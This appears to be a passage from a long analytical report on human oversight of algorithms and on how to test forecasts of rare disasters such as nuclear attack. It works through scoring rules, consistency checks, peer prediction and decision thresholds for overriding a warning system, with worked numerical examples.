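Many laws rely on a human overseer to catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people can't do what most of them require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He says the policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

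Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a prominent rule of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, including amendments up to 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

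Overseers don't have this legal protection yet. Under *Article 113*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight bodies. The duty won't cover missile warning, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

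Green's objection applies to much of Article 14. The radiologists in the lung-scan study could override the AI at any time, and many had probably heard of automation bias, but nobody can tell whether they were resisting it. Knowing about a bias does little to protect people who can't tell when it is affecting them. For remote biometric identification, the article also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

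Others reply that unreliable overseers are a reason to design oversight better. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that institutions should expect overseers to fail and build in safeguards, as democracies do with officials. Green's proposal is compatible with this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and then submit the plan to public review.

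The two positions are close, and much of their disagreement is about whether an agency can run the test. It often can, by planting errors in the system's output and counting how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject. A warning centre could do the same in a simulator with faulty sensors and mistaken classifications. If its officers accepted most of the planted errors, their right to override would offer little protection. If they caught most, the centre would have evidence that they can recognise those faults, but still wouldn't know how they would respond to the first real attack.

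## Testing calibration when answers almost never arrive

Planted errors can show whether an officer notices a faulty sensor, but not whether the officer, or an AI system, gives the right probability of an attack. The usual way to check those probabilities is to collect many forecasts, wait for the outcomes and score the forecasts against them.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it stays dry. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same forecast scores −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.11 if it rains and −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and under either rule forecasters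 do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

The rules treat rare disasters very differently. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%:

| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, quiet year | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier score, disaster | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Logarithmic score, quiet year | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic score, disaster | 4.6 | 6.9 |

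If two forecasters give a disaster very low probabilities, one ten times the other, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same. Someone who had called it impossible would get a Brier score of 1, which is hardly worse, but an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend logarithmic scoring for forecasts of catastrophes, so that forecasters have a strong reason not to dismiss the risk.

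An average score can also hide skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who gets every rare event exactly right but only guesses at the coin flips has an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but is somewhat better than chance on the coin flips, gets a better score, about 0.1.

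Good calibration can mislead too. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling rainy days from dry ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that on questions about unlikely events, repeating the base rate can produce better calibration than a real attempt to forecast.

### Why waiting fails

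Suppose the true risk is 1% a year, so the forecaster who says 1% is right. In each quiet year, the other forecaster gains about 0.009 on the logarithmic score. In a disaster year, the right forecaster gains about 2.3. On average, the right forecaster's lead grows by:

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.014 a year

A lead in logarithmic score converts directly into odds. A lead of 3.0 means that the record is about 20 times more probable if the leading forecaster is right, since e³ ≈ 20. At the average rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes:

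3.0 / 0.014 ≈ 210 years

There is a 37% chance that the first century passes without a disaster, in which case the record would favour the wrong forecaster by about 2.5 to 1. A single disaster wouldn't settle which forecaster is right either, because it would multiply the odds by only ten.

People who have watched a long quiet period often want to know something simpler, which is how high the risk could still be. Statisticians use the *rule of three*. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which makes 81 quiet years:

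3 / 81 ≈ 3.7% a year

At that risk, nuclear use would be more likely than not within 19 years. The long peace is therefore consistent with both a negligible risk and one that most people would find alarming. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% would take 300 years without nuclear use, assuming the risk stayed the same throughout.

### Near misses

One way to test calibration sooner is to count events that could have led to the disaster but didn't. These are more common, so their rate is easier to measure. From 1977 to 1983, American command posts held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about possible missile attacks. Anyone who believed that sensors almost never falsely indicate an attack would have learned otherwise within weeks.

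What near misses can't reveal is how near they were. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of only one case in which a false warning had led a national leader to consider launching at once. The leader didn't launch. To estimate the probability of something that has never happened, they start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then update on the cases. With one case and no launch, the average estimate is:

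(0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3

Ten cases without a launch would lower the estimate to 1/12. The estimate of 1/3 comes mostly from the starting assumption, and a different assumption would give a very different answer.

Oddly, when Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, their model gave each alarm a higher chance of escalating, because there were fewer examples of people stopping one. A near miss is evidence both of danger and that something prevented the disaster.

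People also disagree about what counts as a close call. In 1997 Tetlock's group asked 34 forecasters how often the United States and the Soviet Union had come very close to nuclear war, and whether they thought nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust. Those who thought it fragile saw many more close calls (a correlation of 0.79). If both sides cite close calls as evidence, each will mostly find support for what it already believed.

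### Breaking the event into steps

A forecaster can also divide the disaster into steps and estimate each one. Engineers do this for nuclear power plants with a *fault tree*, a diagram of which failures must happen together to cause an accident. Barrett and colleagues built one for a nuclear war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The main path has three steps:

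1. The warning system gives a false indication serious enough for a threat assessment conference.
2. Staff promote it to a missile attack conference, which brings in the leader.
3. The leader decides to launch.

The yearly rate for this path is the rate of the first step multiplied by the probabilities of the other two. For example, one such alarm a year, a 5% chance of promotion and a 10% chance of launch would give a rate of 0.5% a year. The full model treats crises and calm periods separately and adds other paths, such as a terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country.

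The researchers ran the model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. The median estimate was 0.9% a year, and 90% of the estimates fell between 0.02% and 7%, a 350-fold range. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm that came outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%.

Such a wide range can't show whether a forecaster who says 1% is more accurate than one who says 0.1%. But the model can show when someone's overall forecast doesn't fit their own view of the steps. It also shows which steps matter most, including how long leaders have to decide. If both countries credibly moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Barrett and colleagues put more trust in ranges and trends like these than in any single figure.

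A fault tree can't show a path that its builders left out, and the builders of this one warn that their estimate may be too low because many paths are missing. The estimate can also be badly wrong if steps that look separate share a cause. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false warning on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both give false warnings on one day in a million. But if a tenth of the satellite's false warnings come from a fault that also causes a false radar warning, both happen on about one day in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

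Even the measured steps may be out of date, because the alarm rates came from 1977 to 1983 and the American warning command seems to have stopped publishing them soon afterwards. The researchers checked their answer against history, but the absence of such a war in the 37 years the model covers could rule out only a yearly risk above 8%. They concede that many readers will find 8% too high for this to be a useful test.

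### Shorter-run questions as stand-ins

Perhaps forecasters can be tested on events that would come before a disaster, since nobody can wait for the disaster itself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest building trees of questions about such events. A good question is about an event that is informative and reasonably likely to happen. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of a wider nuclear war, but it is so unlikely that asking about it teaches us almost nothing. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people are much more likely, but they barely change the long-run risk.

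A proposed *evidence ratio* compares questions. Forecasters estimate the long-run risk twice, once supposing that the early event happens and once supposing that it doesn't. The ratio is high if the two sets of estimates are far apart and the forecasters agree within each set. The question of whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would get a ratio near zero.

These questions can catch a forecaster whose theory gets early events wrong. Someone who expects a rapid slide towards war and predicts several skirmishes that never happen loses some credibility. But the evidence ratio only measures whether forecasters *believe* an early event matters. If they all have the same wrong theory, a useless question can get an excellent ratio, and those who answer it correctly will earn trust they don't deserve.

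### Consistency checks

Some forecasts can be shown to be inconsistent before the outcome is known. If someone puts the chance of war in the next three years below the chance of war next year, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested AI systems for contradictions like this. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse as well as better over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record.

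Paleka later worked on *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which measures how bad a contradiction is by treating the forecasts as prices in a betting market. If the prices contradict each other, a clever trader can make a profit whatever happens, and the size of the guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. Suppose a system puts the chance of an attack at p, and its answer to "What is the chance of *no* attack?" implies a chance of r. In the type of market the researchers use, the guaranteed profit is:

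profit = −2 ln(√(p × r) + √((1 − p) × (1 − r)))

They count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. The formula gives these results:

| Stated chance of attack | Chance implied by the other answer | Profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.9% | 0.0004 | Pass |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.012 | Fail |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.005 | Pass |

The first two rows have the same gap of 1.9 percentage points, but the measure is over 30 times higher in the second because it is more sensitive near 0 and 100%. This makes it suitable for rare events, but the third row still passes even though one answer is ten times the other. Anyone who checks forecasts of rare disasters therefore needs a stricter limit.

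Changing the length of time gives another check. A constant, independent risk of 1% a year adds up to:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% over a century

Tetlock and colleagues found that human forecasters who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more mostly raised it too little for longer periods.

A consistency check can't show which of two consistent forecasters is right. A forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 1% a year and 63% a century passes, as does one who puts it at 0.1% and 9.5%. Failing the check can be a reason to distrust an AI system's forecast, but passing it is weak evidence that the forecast is accurate.

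### Scoring people against one another

When there is no outcome, a forecast can still be compared with other people's answers, an approach called *peer prediction*. In its original form, it scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's report. If one restaurant inspector's finding of a dirty kitchen makes a second inspector more likely to find the same, the first gets a good score when the second agrees. The organiser has to know beforehand how strongly such reports are correlated, which is hard to know about something nobody has seen.

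*Bayesian truth serum*, which the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't need that knowledge. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether Sydney is the capital of Australia:

- Sixty say yes, and expect only 10% of people to say no.
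- Forty know that the capital is Canberra and say no. They expect to be outnumbered, and predict that 30% will say no.

The method uses a geometric average of the predictions, which is about 15.5% for "no" and 81.4% for "yes". The main part of each person's score (here, higher is better) is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

score for "no" = ln(0.40 / 0.155) ≈ +0.95

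score for "yes" = ln(0.60 / 0.814) ≈ −0.31

So the correct minority answer wins because people who know it also know that many others don't. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of how others answered.

Suppose all 100 people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect everyone to agree. The actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so everyone scores ln(1) = 0. They would get the same score if Sydney were the capital. The calculation uses only what people said, so an error they all share can't affect it.

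*Reciprocal scoring* is simpler and relies on choosing good forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong records into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. In their first study, on questions that had answers, people who used this method were as accurate as people whose scores depended on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group that expected no such scoring. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by how many COVID-19 deaths each would prevent. Those rankings can't be checked against outcomes, because nobody can see what would have happened under the other policies.

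The weakness is that any forecast is safe if everyone expects everyone else to make it. The researchers imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. They get a prize only if all three agree, so once they settle on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing. If Bob and Charlie know that one forecaster always does the careful work, they do better by doing it too. But careful people can still share a mistake. Suppose the true yearly risk of some disaster is 2%, but both teams rely on the same flawed history and have a median of 0.2%. With errors in percentage points:

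- A forecaster who says 0.2% has a squared error of (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.
- A forecaster who says 2% has a squared error of (2 − 0.2)² = 3.24.

The only person who is right gets the worst score.

Reciprocal scoring is also a poor way to find people who should override a machine. Good overrides often depend on information that others lack (section 4), and a forecaster who expects the other team not to know something has a reason to leave it out of the forecast. The researchers suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team helps when the information is in an obscure foreign news article, but not when it comes from a phone call that only one officer received.

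The same problem is worse when AI systems are scored against one another. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some of its mistakes. The AI weather models in section 3 tended to be wrong about the same record-breaking events, so scoring them against one another would have made their errors look correct.

### Does short-run skill carry over?

All these methods would matter less if people who forecast ordinary events well were also good at forecasting long-range or very unlikely ones. Tetlock and colleagues had a rare chance to test this in 2022, when they could score forecasts they had collected in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change.

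Experts on nuclear proliferation forecast that topic better than other forecasters did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). Experts on borders had no advantage on questions about borders (0.097 against 0.092). *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, adds that the proliferation experts' lead grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, although the questions may have been fairly easy.

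So some long-range skill exists, but the study provides little evidence about 1% risks. It had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The events weren't very rare, since 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding down to zero if a probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

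In 1997 they also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That gave Tetlock and colleagues a way to show how much the ranking of forecasters depends on a disaster that didn't happen:

| | Proliferation experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for the next 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Average forecast for the next 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Logarithmic score, with no nuclear use | 0.09 | 0.21 |
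| Logarithmic score if it had happened by 2007 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

The experts look better because they saw less danger and nothing happened. One nuclear explosion in a war would have reversed the ranking. Their good record on nuclear war is therefore weak evidence of skill, though their record on proliferation is real evidence of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to connect short-run accuracy with views about disaster. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts. According to the institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

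In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that two groups of forecasters did little to change each other's views, despite having four months and an incentive to persuade each other. Perfectly rational people weighing weak evidence should have come closer to agreement. The researchers think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome was likely to show they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term, but not for the short term.

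Waiting won't settle this disagreement. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity went extinct, and survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by only (1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03), or about 1.03 to 1.

The tournament also included shorter-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Experts were further off on the 2024 cost of green hydrogen. They predicted $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

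Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of unlikely events on the list, which didn't happen. A device that always displays "no attack" has a good record for the same reason, so losing to the rule doesn't show that the forecasters would miss a disaster.

The most important result for choosing whom to trust about disasters was that forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. An official who wants to know whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth therefore can't just ask the people with the best scores. But the 38 questions resolved so far are too few to show that no connection exists, and more will resolve in 2030.

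### Testing people and AI systems

AI systems are easier to test than people in some ways. A person who has just estimated the chance of an attack at 1% will remember that answer when asked for the chance of no attack. A language model can answer each question in a fresh session, so researchers can ask the same question in thousands of forms and look for contradictions. They can also do this during an emergency, but as with the cyclone forecasts in section 3, repetition won't reveal an error that the system makes every time.

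Researchers can also test a model by asking it to forecast past events. People who lived through the 2008 financial crisis can't make an honest forecast of it now, but a model trained only on text written before 2008 could. Most models were trained on text that describes the crisis, so they may reproduce the outcome instead of forecasting it. Removing names and dates may not help if the model can still identify the event. A model trained only on the earlier text avoids this problem, but it isn't the model an official would use today.

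The choice of historical cases also affects the results. If researchers test a system on 50 crises and 50 quiet periods, crises are far more common in the test than in reality, so the system's stated probabilities may look badly calibrated even if they would be right in ordinary use. The test can still measure a likelihood ratio. A system that raises the alarm in 40 of the crises and 5 of the quiet periods has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, which an official can combine with a separate estimate of the base rate of crises.

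Most published tests of AI calibration have not covered very low probabilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examined AI models that forecast series of numbers, such as sales or temperatures. It tested their extremes only at the 10% and 90% levels and left 0.1% to future work. Models that were overconfident in general tended to be more overconfident at the extremes it tested. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes earlier research showing that a forecast can pass the standard calibration tests and still be unreliable about extreme events.

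*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates much lower probabilities, down to about one in a billion, but they are the probabilities that a language model will produce a particular harmful output. Like a fault tree, its method multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. The results don't show whether the model's forecasts are accurate, since a model that almost never produces a harmful sentence may still be wrong about the chance of a pandemic.

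The most promising way to test calibration is to use many questions in one year instead of one question a year for many years. With one question a year, it takes about 210 years to tell a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%. The same calculation works for 210 unrelated questions that all resolve this year, if each event really has a 1% chance. Programs can now write thousands of forecasting questions, and an AI system can answer them all much faster than a team of people could.

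To check forecasts of 0.1%, researchers would need about 10,000 questions to expect even ten events. A good result would show that the system's 0.1% forecasts are right on average across all those topics. But forecasters can be skilled at one task and not another, like the weather forecasters who predicted rain better than hail. If one of the 10,000 questions were about nuclear war, the system could underestimate the probability of war tenfold and its overall score would hardly change.

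## The cost of each error and the direction of an override

An official may never find out whether the chance of a disaster was 1% or 0.1%, but sometimes the same action is best either way. Someone who smells smoke should look in the kitchen even if a reliable smoke alarm is silent, because looking takes a minute and a fire could destroy the house.

An override can make sense even if it increases the number of errors. Acting on the Belgian doctors' gut feelings in section 2 would have caught two missed infections and caused 44 false alarms. If the override leads only to a fuller examination, it is worthwhile as long as missing an infection is more than 22 times as bad as examining a child unnecessarily, and most parents would say it is.

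### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. The loss from a miss, M, is how much worse things turn out if the danger is real and nobody acts than if someone does. The loss from a false alarm, F, is how much worse things turn out if someone acts and there is no danger. On average, doing nothing loses p × M and acting loses (1 − p) × F, so acting is better when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

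which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes this formula for computer-security alerts, in place of a default threshold such as 50%. The threshold can also be above 50%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula to donated kidneys. If wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal order of offers is twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, the system should keep it there only when the chance that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

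M includes only the harm that acting would prevent. Launching missiles doesn't stop the ones already on their way, so the loss from failing to launch is much smaller than the loss from the attack.

When one error is worse than the other, an override can be justified in one direction but not the other. Missing a fire is worse than checking the kitchen needlessly, so someone who smells smoke should check even when the alarm is silent, but someone who smells nothing shouldn't ignore a sounding alarm. This holds even if their nose is equally reliable in both cases.

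The losses can also determine whether a person or a machine should decide. In the Wisconsin bail trial from section 4, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated when the judge was clearly preferable to the algorithm. For preventing missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without it. For preventing new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these ratios, the data no longer clearly favoured the judge.

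### A worked alarm

Suppose a warning system checks every hour whether a nuclear attack is under way. The chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, or a little under 1% a year. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one quiet hour out of 10,000, or slightly less than once a year. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900, so when it sounds:

odds of an attack = (1 / 999,999) × 9,900 ≈ 1 / 101

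The chance that the attack is real is therefore only about 1%, much the same as for the smoke alarm in section 1.

Now suppose the officer on duty doubts the alarm, and that such a doubt is 20 times as likely when an alarm is false as when it is real. If the doubt is independent of the system's evidence, its likelihood ratio is 1/20:

odds after the doubt = (1 / 101) × (1 / 20) = 1 / 2,020

That is a chance of about 0.05%. The doubt must rest on something new, such as a fault the officer recognises. An officer who doubts the alarm because attacks are rare adds no information, since the one-in-a-million figure already accounts for that.

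The case against launching doesn't depend on that doubt. If the chance that the alarm is real is 1%, launching makes sense only if failing to launch in a real attack would be more than 101 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. An officer who refuses to launch on the alarm can therefore be right without being a better judge of attacks than the system. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Petrov later put the odds that the 1983 alarm was real at 50/50. Even at those odds, launching would have been the better choice only if failing to launch in a real attack was worse than launching by mistake.

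The doubt matters for actions that do less harm if the alarm is false. If failing to put bomber crews on alert in a real attack is 1,000 times as bad as alerting them for nothing, alerting them is justified when the probability of an attack is above about 0.1%. The probability is above that threshold given the alarm alone, but the doubt lowers it below the threshold.

A second alarm of the same quality, from an independent system, would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 99%. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes the same effect in medicine, where one positive test for a rare disease means little but repeated tests eventually give a clear answer, as long as they are independent. If one fault set off both alarms, the chance would still be 1%.

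### Both must agree, or either may act

An organisation can also allow for unequal losses in its rules about who has to agree. Suppose a person and a machine each raise a false alarm in 2% of quiet cases and miss 20% of real dangers, and that their errors are independent. If both must agree before anyone acts, a false alarm needs two errors at once:

false alarms = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

misses = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

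If either may act alone, a miss needs two errors:

false alarms = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%

misses = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) point out in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* that the choice between these rules matters only when the two judges disagree. The organisation should let either act if acting is worthwhile, on average, in those cases. Here the person and the machine disagree in 32% of real dangers and 3.92% of quiet cases, so disagreement is about 8.2 times as likely when the danger is real. If one case in 100 is a real danger, letting either act is better when a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If one case in a million is real, a miss has to be more than 120,000 times as bad.

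There is reason to require that the person and the model agree before a missile launch, because mistakes are irreversible and attacks are extremely rare. For testing passengers from a city with a strange outbreak, it may be better to let either one order a test. Under both rules, the person can override the model in only one direction. A person can veto a launch but can't order one alone, and a health official can order tests the model didn't recommend but can't cancel the ones it did.

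These benefits shrink quickly when the person and the machine make the same mistakes:

| Correlation between their errors | Both must agree: false alarms | Both must agree: misses | Either may act: false alarms | Either may act: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 36% | 3.96% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.53% | 32% | 3.47% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 28% | 2.98% | 12% |
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |

When both judges must agree, a correlation of only 0.25 makes false alarms 13 times as common as they would be with no correlation. At a correlation of 1, the second judge adds nothing under either rule.

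Shared errors are common in practice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis before seeing an AI system's answer. In one, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel. The doctors were wrong in 23% of judgments and the AI in 27%. Both were wrong in 13%, compared with about 6% if their errors had been independent, which is a correlation of about 0.36. The doctors' final decisions were more accurate (80%) than their first answers (77%) or the AI's (73%), so shared errors didn't remove the whole benefit.

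Shared errors can remove all of the gain in detection from a second test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined a stool test for bowel cancer that had detected 9 of 10 cancers. If a second test made independent errors, counting either positive result would raise detection from 90% to 99%. In fact, the second test missed the same cancer as the first, and 48 more people without cancer got a positive result. Ten cancers are too few to give a precise estimate, but the example shows how assuming independent errors can overstate the benefit of a second test.

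Replacing the person with another AI system may not help much either. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, so a majority of three answers was hardly better than a single answer. Models from different families still shared many errors, though fewer.

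Li and Hai also measured how the voting rule affects the average loss, which was 60.25 on their scale under majority voting. Choosing the number of votes needed according to the cost of each error cut it to 52.50, and allowing for shared errors as well cut it to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from accounting for the costs.

An officer who has seen the system's alarm is no longer an independent judge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term *correlation neglect* for treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. If both the system and the officer report an attack, the president should ask whether the officer had any evidence besides the alarm.

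Giving more people the power to act alone also makes it more likely that one of them will act wrongly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If four well-meaning people can each take a harmful action, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%. The same applies to vetoes. If five people can each block a response, and each independently misses 20% of real dangers, only about a third of real dangers get a response.

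Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should demand stronger evidence before acting alone. They acknowledge that this standard might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They suggest that people may remember lone dissenters who were right better than those who did harm.

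### When waiting is worth it

Often a person can also wait and check. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment *quasi-option value*, as defined by the OECD.

Suppose a miss costs 1,000, a false alarm costs 100, and a check that reveals the truth costs 1. If the danger is real, the delay costs another 100. The average losses are then:

- ignoring the warning: 1,000 × p
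- acting now: 100 × (1 − p)
- waiting for the check: 1 + 100 × p

Waiting is best if p is between 0.11% and 49.5%. Without the check, the threshold for acting would be 9.1%. The chance to check therefore makes it sensible to take weaker warnings seriously and to hold back on much stronger ones. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two similar thresholds for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once.

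If the harm from delay is 900 instead of 100, waiting is best only for probabilities between 1% and 9.9%. If acting late is no better than not acting, there is no reason to wait. Doing nothing can also be as irreversible as acting. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, an official who waits 12 days for better data faces 16 times as many cases and may have lost the chance to contain it.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an analyst's choice between warning now and waiting for the next signal, which depends partly on how long the response takes to prepare. The paper applies the model to Pearl Harbor. US intelligence intercepted no radio signals it could attribute to the Japanese carriers after 26 November 1941, and some analysts reported that nothing indicated the fleet had left home waters. But a fleet on its way to attack Hawaii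 was likely to keep silent, so the silence was itself evidence. An analyst who waited for a clearer signal would have received none before the attack on 7 December.

Extra time can reduce both false alarms and misses, unlike a change of threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that the time pressure of launching while under attack could lead a president to ignore a real attack or respond to a false one.

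### Objections

*A veto that is always used disables the system.* If one alarm gives a 1% chance of attack and a launch requires at least 50%, the officer should veto every launch based on a single alarm. For launch decisions, the system would then be as useless as the device in section 1 that always displays "no attack". But a second independent alarm would raise the chance to 99%, so the veto needn't be permanent. Officers should therefore decide in advance what evidence would persuade them not to veto. If no evidence would, they have in effect switched the system off, which may be the right policy, but the government should choose it openly.

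As M grows, the threshold approaches zero, so anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify acting on the faintest hunch. *Removable Defects* (2026) acknowledges that rising stakes push any detector "toward paranoia". One reply is that if a missed attack could end civilisation, so could a launch on a false alarm, and the formula can't compare two unlimited losses.

Cheap actions also become expensive when repeated. If a hunch leads to airport tests costing $1 million, one such hunch a year is affordable, but 200 equally weak ones would cost $200 million. Blum and Paté-Cornell note that if alerts had no downside, their model would issue them immediately. Real alerts always have one, because people respond less to a source that is usually wrong. An organisation can limit the damage by setting a total budget for precautions based on hunches, so that it has to choose which ones to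 act on.

People who disagree about the losses may still agree about what to do. In the worked alarm, a general who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a mistaken launch and a diplomat who thinks a miss is half as bad as one should both refuse to launch, because both ratios are below 101. The kidney researchers tested ratios from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 91% down to 10%. If p falls between people's thresholds, better forecasting may not settle the argument, and someone with the authority to weigh the losses has to decide.

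*Nobody can check the base rate.* This is the most serious objection, because the result depends so heavily on it. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) says of the probability of accidental nuclear war that "we don't know what P is". The same is true of a deliberate attack. With the same warning system, different base rates give:

| Chance of an attack in this hour | Chance that the alarm is real | After the officer's doubt |
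|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 5% |

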